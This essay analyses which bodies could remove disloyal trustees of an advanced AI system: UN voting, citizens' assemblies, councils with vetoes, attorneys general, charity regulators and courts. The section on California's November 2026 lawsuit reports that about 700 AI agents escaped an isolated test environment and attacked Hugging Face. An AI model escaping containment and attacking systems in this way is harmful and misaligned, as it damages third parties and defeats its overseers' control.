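But a government that wanted to protect the trustees could threaten or bribe the voters. Before the 2022 vote, Russia warned other countries that even an abstention would be an "unfriendly gesture" with consequences for relations, as Shepparton News reported. The trustees of an AI system could also offer governments cheap access to it in return for votes. A secret ballot would make such deals harder to enforce, but it would keep citizens from knowing how their own government voted.

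Nobody can bribe the members of a citizens' assembly before the lottery picks them. Afterwards, a rich government could easily afford to bribe 334 of the 1,000 members, which is enough to block a two-thirds vote. Organisers could keep the members' names secret until after a secret ballot, but governments that monitor their citizens' internet use might still identify some of them.

Whoever writes the question can influence the answer. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process* describes how an expert committee chose the question and prepared the information booklet for the 2021 assembly. Asking "Should trustees who served one government be removed?" encourages a different answer from asking "Should the trust change its leaders during a crisis?" A deed can reduce this danger by fixing the question in advance and requiring the booklet to give equal space to the accused trustees and their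 accusers.

Landemore suggests using AI companies' own models to consult hundreds of millions of people within months, before slower human assemblies meet. She accepts that these models are not neutral and can understate how widely moral views vary across the world. These problems would be more serious in a removal vote, because the accused trustees might control the system that summarised the public's verdict on them.

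### Applying the six tests to the nine trustees

In the case of the five trustees accused of favouring one government, the three assemblies would do as follows:

- Legal power to act. None of them has authority over the five unless the trust's terms or a treaty grant it. For a citizens' assembly, the terms must also specify who runs the lottery and certifies the result.
- Independence. The favoured government would have only one vote in the General Assembly but could put pressure on its allies. In a citizens' assembly, its own citizens might be afraid to vote against it.
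- Legitimacy. The General Assembly has the widest recognition among governments, while a lottery comes closest to treating individuals equally. A world parliament would combine some of both advantages, if states ever agreed to create one.
- Access to evidence. All three would depend on others to get the logs. The General Assembly has appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, but Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes its task as writing annual reports, which is very different from searching a trustee's computers.
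- Speed. The General Assembly took days to act in 2022. The 2021 and 2026 citizens' assemblies each took about six months from the lottery to the last session. A standing panel would be quicker, but its members would be easier to identify and bribe.
- Ability to enforce. None of them commands the staff or the machines. The General Assembly's control of the UN budget would not help either, unless the UN paid for the AI system.

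An assembly could do better with a narrower job. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to setting values and to reviewing whether an institution acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes access to dangerous information. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly has set beforehand.

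In the case of the nine trustees, investigators would establish what the five did, and the assembly would decide whether it was a betrayal of humanity. That suits a case in which the five admit the facts but deny any breach. Some other body would have to suspend the five until the assembly voted. If the vote took six months, an interim operator would control the AI system throughout, so the removal clause should set a deadline for the vote and specify what happens if the assembly misses it.

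## Giving the power to a council of states

A council of ten or twenty governments could decide much faster than an assembly of 193. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has both kinds of body. Its Board of Governors has one governor for each of 191 member countries and normally meets once a year. Its Executive Board has 25 directors and usually meets several times a week, according to the IMF.

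A small council can also look at secret evidence. Suppose the proof against the five trustees came from a spy inside the favoured government. The country employing the spy might show that proof to a few allies, but is unlikely to show it to the whole General Assembly or to 1,000 people chosen by lottery. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members for a joint AI project, and five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. A council loses this advantage if the favoured government is a member, because that government would see the evidence and might identify the spy.

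The other four founders are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought, a research group, includes them because the world's chip industry depends on them. They could cut off supplies to trustees who refused to leave. A government with the trustees' data centres in its territory could send in the police. But the nine countries have less than a tenth of the world's people, and Forethought concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

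### Voting rules in three existing councils

The UN Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two years. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto a decision that is not procedural by voting no. Since 1946 the Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto. When peace is under threat, the Council can give orders that bind every UN member, so its vote to remove a trustee could have more legal force than a General Assembly vote.

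A country's votes in the IMF depend mainly on its quota, which also determines how much it pays in. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) lists the United States with 16.49% of the votes, Japan with 6.14% and China with 6.08%. Most decisions need half the votes, but some important ones need 85%. All the other members together have only 83.51%, so the United States can block those decisions alone, even though no rule mentions an American veto. Dismissing the IMF's managing director needs only an ordinary majority on the Executive Board, not 85%.

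The International Seabed Authority is the closest of the three to a trustee for humanity. It controls mining of the deep seabed outside national waters, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires it to act on behalf of mankind as a whole. Its Council has 36 members in five groups:

- four of the largest consumers or importers of the minerals found there;
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining;
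- four major exporters of the same minerals, including developing countries that depend on selling them;
- six developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked or island states; and
- 18 countries chosen to balance the regions of the world.

The Council tries to reach consensus first. If it can't, most decisions on important matters need the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority of any "chamber" can block them. Each group of four is a chamber, and the developing countries in the last two groups form another. Three large investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support, but no country can do so alone.

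### Measuring what a veto does

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), the sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to measure how easily a voting rule lets a body make decisions. His measure is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a motion. With 15 members, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. If a motion needs at least nine yes votes, 9,949 of those combinations (30.4%) pass it.

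If five members have vetoes, a motion passes only when all five vote yes, along with at least four of the other ten. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting power in the UN Security Council*, calculate that only 848 combinations of votes, or 2.6% of those possible, meet that condition. They get about 4% if the five can also abstain without blocking the motion. With no vetoes, the share would be 30.4%. A single veto would reduce it to 19.8%, and each further veto would remove more than a third of what is left.

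Coleman found the original Security Council "nearly immobilized". A resolution needed seven votes from its 11 members, including all five permanent members, so only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes, or 2.8%, would pass one. The enlargement to 15 members in 1965 lowered that share slightly.

These percentages treat every combination of votes as equally likely, so they are not forecasts. In practice, diplomats bargain before a vote, allies vote together, and sponsors often drop a motion they expect to lose. Coleman warned that analysing the rules alone cannot predict behaviour. A motion to remove a widely hated trustee might pass easily even under a rule that scores 2.6%.

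However, the council could not remove a trustee that had the support of even one member with a veto. Suppose the five accused trustees are serving a permanent member of the Security Council. They would stay in office even if the other 14 members all voted to remove them. This is also the most likely case, because the governments best placed to gain control of advanced AI include the United States and China, and both have vetoes. The council could probably still remove trustees who were corrupt or incompetent, or who served a minor power.

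### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over this problem in 1946 with atomic energy. On 14 June the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

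Baruch wanted swift penalties for offences such as building a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Since the permanent members could veto any punishment by the Security Council, he asked that the veto not apply to these offences. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said in the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He argued there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

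Baruch added this demand himself. The American report he based the plan on had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic".

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing simply to ban atomic weapons. The Spectator (1946) took his statement to mean that Russia would resist any attempt to weaken the veto. In November, Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, but he wanted it within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

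The commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says the plan then went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. In June 1948 the Council voted nine to two for an American resolution on the commission's work, but the Soviet Union vetoed it, according to the U.S. State Department. A state with a veto in an existing body can use it to block the creation of a new body in which no state would have a veto.

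Giving way on the veto probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Time's *The Inflexibles* also raised a practical objection to Baruch's clause, that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse punishment too, whatever it had signed.

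Baruch was concerned with punishing states. His speech gave no procedure for dismissing the Authority's managers, although they would have controlled the world's most dangerous technology. Someone drafting an AI trust has to provide for both punishing states and dismissing trustees, because a government might protect the trustees in return for their help.

### Voting rules in proposals for AI

Several recent proposals would have governments jointly control or restrict advanced AI. Some are very general. For example, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that major governments could set up a joint project and that an international authority would probably have to inspect the most capable systems, but it gave no voting rules. Others are detailed enough to show whether anyone could dismiss the people in charge.

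Forethought bases its joint project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% of the shares would go to all countries in good standing, which roughly means those that do not train the most advanced models on their own. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them alone but would normally need other members' votes to pass them.

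Choosing the company that develops the AI is a major decision under this plan, but there is no procedure for dismissing that company or the project's leaders. The United States could dismiss anyone it wanted to if dismissal were an ordinary decision, and could block the dismissal of a developer if it were a major one.

The United States might also be able to meet the two-thirds rule alone. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, which is just over two-thirds. In Forethought's summary, major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but its draft treaty omits that condition.

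Two draft treaties do provide for removal. Both would restrict AI development to prevent superintelligence, so the official states could remove is the head of a watchdog, not someone who runs an AI system. The first is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. The treaty's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. The council could recall the watchdog's director-general only by consensus, so either country could block the removal of a director-general who was secretly working for it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this rule and says the council might never grow beyond these two members.

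On Coleman's measure, this council scores nearly ten times higher than the Security Council, because one of the four possible combinations of votes passes. Yet it could not remove a director-general who served either member. The draft limits the damage by setting a four-year term that can be renewed once. Renewal also needs both countries' agreement, so China could refuse to reappoint an American agent after four years, even though it could not dismiss one before then.

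The second draft, *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, appears on the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It gives the five permanent members of the Security Council seats on a 15-member council, alongside ten elected members. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. Two-thirds can appoint or recall the director-general, so the ten elected members could dismiss a director-general whom all five permanent members wanted to keep. The draft should specify whether it means two-thirds of all members or of those voting. A meeting requires only ten members, so under the second reading, if only ten attended and all voted, seven votes would be enough.

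### Why great powers want a veto

The usual argument for a veto is that the most powerful states will not join a council without one. MIRI accepts in its draft that an agreement can work only if both the United States and China join, and that other powerful countries will join only if doing so suits their security and economic interests. If China stayed out of a council that controlled an American AI system, it would have no reason to accept the council's choice of trustee and a strong incentive to build its own system.

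A veto also protects against wrongful removal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines how states could jointly set rules that AI chips would enforce automatically. Without a veto, a group of states could write rules that slowed the chips used by one country, perhaps to make it share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block any change. They would have similar reasons to worry about a power to remove trustees, since a majority could accuse honest trustees of favouritism to replace them with people who favoured the majority.

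But a government that demands a veto must expect its rivals to have one too, so an American veto that protects trustees friendly to Washington would come with a Chinese veto that protects those friendly to Beijing. The paper on chips suggests that states might accept the risk of being outvoted if they are uncertain enough about which state will lose the vote. This argument is strongest before the trustees are chosen, and it will be least persuasive to the country where the AI system runs, which can guess whom the trustees are likely to favour.

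### Ways to avoid a single-state veto

One compromise is to let each great power veto a trustee's appointment but not their removal. The permanent members of the Security Council already have a veto over who becomes UN Secretary-General. With a similar veto over trustees, each could keep out anyone it distrusted. A majority would also gain less from removing honest trustees, because it could not replace them with its own people. But a government whose favourites had lost office could reject every successor. If five of the nine trustees were removed, the other four could carry on. If all nine were removed, the trust's terms would need to name a person or body to act as caretaker, with limited powers, until successors were appointed.

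Another option is to require two separate majorities. An amendment to the IMF's founding treaty must be accepted by three-fifths of its members, holding 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. This keeps a few rich countries from outvoting the rest, but the United States can still block an amendment because it holds more than 15% of the votes. A double majority removes the single-state veto only if each threshold is low enough. Bostrom suggests a possible limit of 20% on any one foreign country's shares in an AI company. If votes were proportional to shares, a country at that limit could block a decision that needed 85% of the votes but not one that needed two-thirds.

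The Seabed Council's chambers could also work in a smaller body. Suppose a 15-member council needs nine votes to remove a trustee, and its five great powers form a chamber. If three of them must vote no to block a removal, 24.1% of possible vote combinations would remove the trustee. If two are enough, 12.3% would. If each great power had a veto, only 2.6% would. Either chamber rule still gives the great powers more protection than the other members.

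| Rule for removal in a council of 15 | Combinations that pass | Can one great power block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nine votes, no vetoes | 30.4% | No |
| Nine votes, unless three of five great powers vote no | 24.1% | No |
| Ten votes, no vetoes | 15.1% | No |
| Nine votes, unless two of five great powers vote no | 12.3% | No |
| Nine votes, five vetoes, accused state barred from voting | 3.9% | Yes, unless it is the accused state |
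| Nine votes, five vetoes | 2.6% | Yes |

Barring the accused government from voting barely changes the percentage, but it addresses the case of the five trustees. The favoured government would lose its veto over their removal and would need another great power to use its veto to protect them. Britain might do that for the United States, or Russia for China, so this rule works better with a chamber than with individual vetoes.

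The UN Charter already contains a limited rule against states voting on their own disputes. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council is trying to settle it peacefully, but may vote when the Council is considering sanctions or force. Governments have rarely followed even this rule in recent decades. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine.

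A removal clause would also have to specify who decides whether a government has an interest in the case and so loses its vote. If the accusers decide, they can name a rival in the charge just to take away its vote. If the council decides and that decision can be vetoed, an accused government with a veto can block its own exclusion. An independent court or panel could decide before the council meets, after checking whether there is serious evidence against the government named. The clause should arguably also bar from voting any government that would gain control of the AI system if the trustees left.

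A drafter can also change what happens when the council fails to agree. If the trustees' term ended every year unless all the great powers renewed it, a friendly government could no longer keep them in office by voting no, but any hostile one could remove them that way or demand favours for its vote. The same problem arises in the paper on chips, where the rules would expire after a few months unless states approved new ones. One of its solutions is to let a majority of states extend the old rules. Similarly, a majority of the council could renew the trustees' term each year, so that no single government could protect or dismiss them.

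The Seabed Council goes further for mining plans. If its expert commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. In an AI trust, an investigating panel could recommend removal, and the trustees would lose office unless the council rejected the recommendation by a similar margin. The favoured government would then need the support of most of the world's powers to save the five. But the panel would in effect make the decision, and governments would fight over its membership instead.

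## Giving the power to attorneys general and charity regulators

Attorneys general and charity regulators can already act by law against disloyal trustees, whereas governments would have to create a council before it could remove anyone. The attorneys general of California and Delaware already supervise the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

### Why a public official enforces charitable trusts

No member of the public is entitled to a charitable trust's property, so a patient normally can't sue when the trustees of a hospital fund spend its money on themselves. English law therefore put charities under the protection of the Crown, and the Attorney General brought cases in the Crown's name. American states gave the same job to their own attorneys general, most of whom are elected statewide.

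Limiting who can sue also protects charities, because honest trustees could spend years in court if any member of the public could sue them. But one office can't watch every charity. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court weighed both concerns and let fellow trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" sue as well. A federal judge describes the decision in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

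In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, so the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". An official elected by a state of about a million residents therefore already legally represents eight billion people.

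### How England removes a charity trustee

In England and Wales, a regulator called the Charity Commission can remove a trustee without going to court. The Charities Act 2011, as later amended, sets out the steps:

1. The Commission opens a formal inquiry. It can then demand documents and answers, and can search premises if a magistrate grants a warrant.
2. It can suspend a trustee if it finds misconduct or mismanagement, or if it needs to protect the charity's property. A suspension lasts up to 12 months and the Commission can extend it to two years in total. Meanwhile, it can appoint an interim manager to run the charity.
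3. Before removing a trustee, it normally gives at least a month's notice and invites a reply.
4. It can remove the trustee if it finds misconduct or mismanagement for which the trustee shares responsibility, and also needs to protect the property. Removal normally bars that person from running any other charity.
5. The trustee has 42 days to appeal to a tribunal, which considers the case afresh and can cancel the order.

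Either misconduct or a threat to the property is enough for suspension, but removal requires both. An AI trust could copy this rule.

The process can be slow. In June 2022 the Commission opened an inquiry into the Captain Tom Foundation, a small family charity named after an army veteran. It published its report in November 2024, having disqualified the veteran's daughter and her husband from serving as trustees for ten and eight years respectively. An inquiry into the five trustees accused of favouring one government would be much harder, and an interim manager might be running the world's most capable AI system until it ended.

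Ministers can't direct the Commission's work, but a minister appoints its chair. If the five were serving the British government, people in other countries would have reason to doubt the Commission's independence.

### Removal in California and Delaware

California's attorney general can investigate a charity but has to ask a judge to remove its directors. The state's Corporations Code lets the attorney general seek removal for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties. But the provision is written for California corporations, so OpenAI's directors could argue that Delaware law decides who may remove them.

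Delaware's corporation statute is even less helpful, because its provision on removing disloyal directors lets the corporation or one of its members apply to the court but doesn't mention the attorney general, who would probably have to rely on the court's general powers over charities. The statute also directs the attorney general to ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers. Revocation would end the corporation without settling who would control the AI afterwards.

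An express removal clause would avoid most of these arguments. California and Delaware had an opportunity to ask OpenAI for one in 2025.

### What the two states obtained from OpenAI

In 2024, OpenAI planned to take its business out of its nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. According to her office, she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which runs the business.

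In October 2025 Jennings issued a statement of no objection to the new structure. Bonta agreed not to object either, in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. Under the memorandum, California obtained:

- 21 days' written notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a serious cut in the foundation's rights over it, or the move of either headquarters out of California;
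- meetings twice a year with members of a foundation board committee, and every three months with senior people from the company;
- the right to hire experts to review the changes that require notice, with the foundation paying the reasonable cost; and
- OpenAI's consent to have disputes under the memorandum decided by the Superior Court in San Francisco.

An incomplete notice doesn't count, so OpenAI can't start the 21-day notice period by sending a vague letter, and the attorney general can demand more information. But he can't veto the change. If he objects, he has about three weeks to persuade a judge to stop it.

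The events that require notice are also all changes to OpenAI's legal structure or location, so they don't cover misuse of its AI. If five of the foundation's directors secretly arranged for one government to have the best models a year before anyone else, the company's mission, its headquarters and who controls it could all stay the same. The foundation would then not have to give notice, and the clause on experts would not give the attorney general a paid team to search for the arrangement.

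Both states did secure checks inside OpenAI. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release, and its chair can't sit on the company's board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. Under Delaware's list of commitments, at least two foundation directors, including that chair, must also be off the company's board within a year.

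Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's list expressly gives the attorney general power to remove the foundation's directors. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but the foundation's board chooses its own members, and neither document names an outsider who can dismiss them. The attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", so he can still use whatever powers the general law gives him, though he would then face the uncertainty over California and Delaware law described above.

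One more sentence in the agreement might have fixed this by letting the San Francisco court remove a foundation director for a serious breach of the mission at the attorney general's request. The foundation could have put the same rule in its bylaws. The states had the most bargaining power while OpenAI was waiting for their decision. California can't add the sentence alone now, because changing the agreement requires OpenAI's consent.

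### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who gave it about $38 million, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself. He sued in August 2024, accusing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. He asked for Altman's removal from the board (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). He also wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

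Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor has no standing to enforce a charitable trust. She relied on earlier California cases and on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, which lists the settlor among those who can sue. Musk had given much of the money through funds that legally owned it before passing it on, but she held that he still had standing. She left it to a trial to decide whether he had attached conditions to his gifts.

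The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. He said the breach was not complete, or he did not know of it, until a 2023 investment by Microsoft removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019.

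The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding on timing and dismissed the claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested he would struggle, because "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. Her ruling that donors have standing is a trial court's decision, so other courts need not follow it.

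Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, which made it hard to say when the breach occurred. A trustee of an AI system could also drift from its purpose in steps that are each too small to justify a lawsuit, until the deadline for suing over the first one had passed. California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to bring many charity claims. A removal clause could go further by letting whoever holds the removal power rely on older conduct for as long as its effects continue.

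Musk also owned a competing AI company, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. Whether or not that is fair, a rival who can ask for a trustee's removal may do so for reasons unrelated to humanity's interests. Attorneys general have political ambitions, but they don't usually have a competing AI business.

### California's suit of November 2026

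Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days.

In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports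 on the incident.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists what Bonta wants from the court:

- orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the danger to the public;
- a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law;
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly; and
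- the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

The list does not include removing directors. The complaint is based on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on charity law. Bonta may have preferred these laws because they don't require him to prove that any director was disloyal. But they address OpenAI's conduct, and the same people could still be in charge of it if he wins.

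The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. The complaint refers to more than 80 times that OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

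The case also shows how hard it is for an official to get evidence. Xinhua reports, citing the complaint, that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A year earlier, it had agreed in the memorandum to provide timely information about its operations. If Bonta is right, regular meetings and subpoenas were not enough to find out what had happened, even though nobody was accusing OpenAI of secretly working for a government.

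Bonta filed the lawsuit about four months after the attack. That is quick for a case of this size, but filing a lawsuit doesn't stop anything by itself. An attorney general who feared that trustees were about to hand an AI system to one government would need to seek an emergency order with much less evidence.

### Whether a state official can serve humanity

The memorandum with OpenAI is an agreement on behalf of the People of California. Its opening paragraphs mention thousands of jobs, over a billion dollars a year for the state's economy, and the prospect of more hiring and tax revenue. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists among the concessions Bonta won "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California", which does not benefit a farmer in Kenya.

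An official who wants to be re-elected has good reason to think this way. California and Delaware together have about 0.5% of the world's people, and nobody else can vote for their attorneys general. Officials in other states have the same incentive. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a lawsuit against OpenAI, and against Altman personally, over "Harms to Floridians".

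The best-known cautionary case about local politics is the Hershey trust in Pennsylvania. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left a fortune in trust for a school for poor children. In 2002 the trust owned about 31% of the Hershey company's shares and had about 77% of the votes. That July, its trustees announced a plan to sell this controlling stake so that the school's money would depend less on one company.

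People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor, a race he later lost. He went to court to stop the sale, arguing that it would harm the community, and a judge temporarily blocked it in September. The trustees gave up the plan, and most of them soon left the board.

The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated the cost in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). They used an event study, which compares a share's actual return around a piece of news with the return expected from the wider market's movements. The difference, called the abnormal return, is an estimate of what investors thought the news was worth.

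Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65.00 after the trustees cancelled it. Klick and Sitkoff found an abnormal return of more than 25% after the announcement and nearly −12% after the cancellation. They calculated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The trust lost roughly $850 million of that, which could have helped the children Fisher was supposed to protect.

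Share prices don't measure the harm to the town if a buyer had closed factories, which was Fisher's main concern. Someone who thinks a charity owes something to its neighbours may consider the loss worth bearing. But the trust was for the children, and the townspeople were Fisher's voters. Klick and Sitkoff studied only one case, so we can't infer from their estimate how often attorneys general put voters ahead of beneficiaries.

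The trustees of an AI system could face a similar conflict. If they wanted to move most of their research to India and Nigeria to spread the benefits more evenly, California's attorney general might call this a breach of duty and ask a court to remove them. A removal clause could discourage such requests by stating that lost jobs or tax revenue in one place are not grounds for removal, and by requiring the attorney general to publish reasons based on the interests of people everywhere.

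Whether an American attorney general would act against the five accused trustees depends largely on which government they are helping. If they are helping China, the attorney general would have strong political reasons to act. If they are helping the United States, many of the attorney general's voters might approve. The president can't dismiss a state attorney general, and California's often sues the federal government. But federal officials could refuse to release secret evidence or argue that national security law overrides the state's claims.

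### The case for using these officials anyway

Attorneys general can already investigate, sue and ask for emergency orders, and local courts can punish people who disobey those orders. Attorneys general don't need a treaty to act, and unlike the UN General Assembly, they can demand OpenAI's records.

Attorneys general have also used these powers. Jennings and Bonta reviewed OpenAI's plans for about a year, and the nonprofit kept control of the business. Jennings is describing her own success, so it's unclear how much of the change was due to the two officials. Other groups were also pressing OpenAI and the officials. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* records a coalition's appeal to Bonta to protect more than $300 billion in nonprofit assets. But OpenAI needed agreement from the officials, not from the coalition.

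Capture is harder when several officials can act, because a trustee who won over one attorney general would still have to worry about the others. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI before California did, mostly over the effects of its chatbot on children and vulnerable adults. Not every attorney general could enforce OpenAI's charitable mission, however, because that authority depends on the state's connection to the charity.

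An attorney general's local loyalties matter less if the official only gathers evidence and brings the case, and a court decides whether to remove the trustee. The clause could also let people in any country submit complaints and require the official to answer serious ones. Without these rules, those people would have no way to make the official act. An attorney general who ignores a good case does not breach the trust, but a trustee that should be removed stays in place.

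### If the trustee moves abroad

A trustee could also try to move out of the official's jurisdiction. OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters in California, but only as far as its directors' duties and the foundation's mission allow. If the directors decided the mission required a move, they would have to give 21 days' notice, which would leave the attorney general time to go to court while OpenAI was still based in California.

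Moving OpenAI's head office to Texas would not end California's or Delaware's authority over it. California's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, and Delaware's authority comes from the foundation's incorporation there. To avoid both, OpenAI would have to reincorporate elsewhere and take its business and assets out of California. Officials would have several chances to seek an order stopping the move.

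The Charity Commission can remove a trustee who is outside England and Wales if the absence gets in the way of running the charity. But this works only while the charity remains under English law. In *Gaudiya Mission v Brahmachary* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that English courts' special powers over charities did not extend to a charity established in India. If a trustee transferred an AI system to a new foreign body, the Commission could still remove the trustee from the English charity, but that charity would no longer control the system.

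Once the move was complete, American judges could still fine or jail directors who stayed in the United States or returned. They could do little about staff and computers in a country that refused to cooperate. A trustee can also copy a model's weights to another country much faster than a court can hear a case. The terms of an AI trust should therefore require a court's consent, not just notice to an official, before the trustees move the weights or change the governing law. Any attempt to do either without consent should be a ground for immediate suspension.

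## Asking a court to remove the trustee

California's attorney general can remove a charity's directors only by persuading a judge to do it. Judges have removed trustees for centuries, mostly in disputes over family money, and could in principle remove the trustee of an AI system too.

### How courts remove trustees now

The leading case in English law is the Privy Council's *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884). Jacob Letterstedt, a brewer in Cape Town, died in 1862 and left most of his estate in trust for his young daughter. He named three executors, who also acted as trustees, and ordered regular inspections of the accounts. By 1866 two of them had died, leaving only the Board of Executors, a local company that did such work for a fee. The Board chose its own people as inspectors and took commissions it had no right to. In 1874 it agreed to refund £21,000. The daughter later sued again, alleging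 corruption and asking the court to remove the Board.

The Cape court refused. The Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from the colonies, found no proof of corruption but removed the Board anyway. The judges took "the welfare of the beneficiaries" as their main guide. A court can remove a trustee even when the accusations are not proven, if keeping the trustee would stop the trust from working properly.

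The judges added that friction between a trustee and a beneficiary is not enough by itself to justify removal. Otherwise a beneficiary could get rid of a careful trustee by picking a quarrel. But they took the hostility in this case into account because the Board's overcharging had caused at least part of it. They also made the daughter pay her own costs of the appeal, partly because she had persisted with fraud charges she could not prove.

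English lawyers still start from this case, according to Boodle Hatfield's *Trustees enduring friction and hostility*. In a more recent case reported by Estates Gazette, the judge thought a breakdown in relations was a reason to remove one trustee, even though the claimant had largely caused it. A second trustee stayed because he had more experience and got on better with the claimant.

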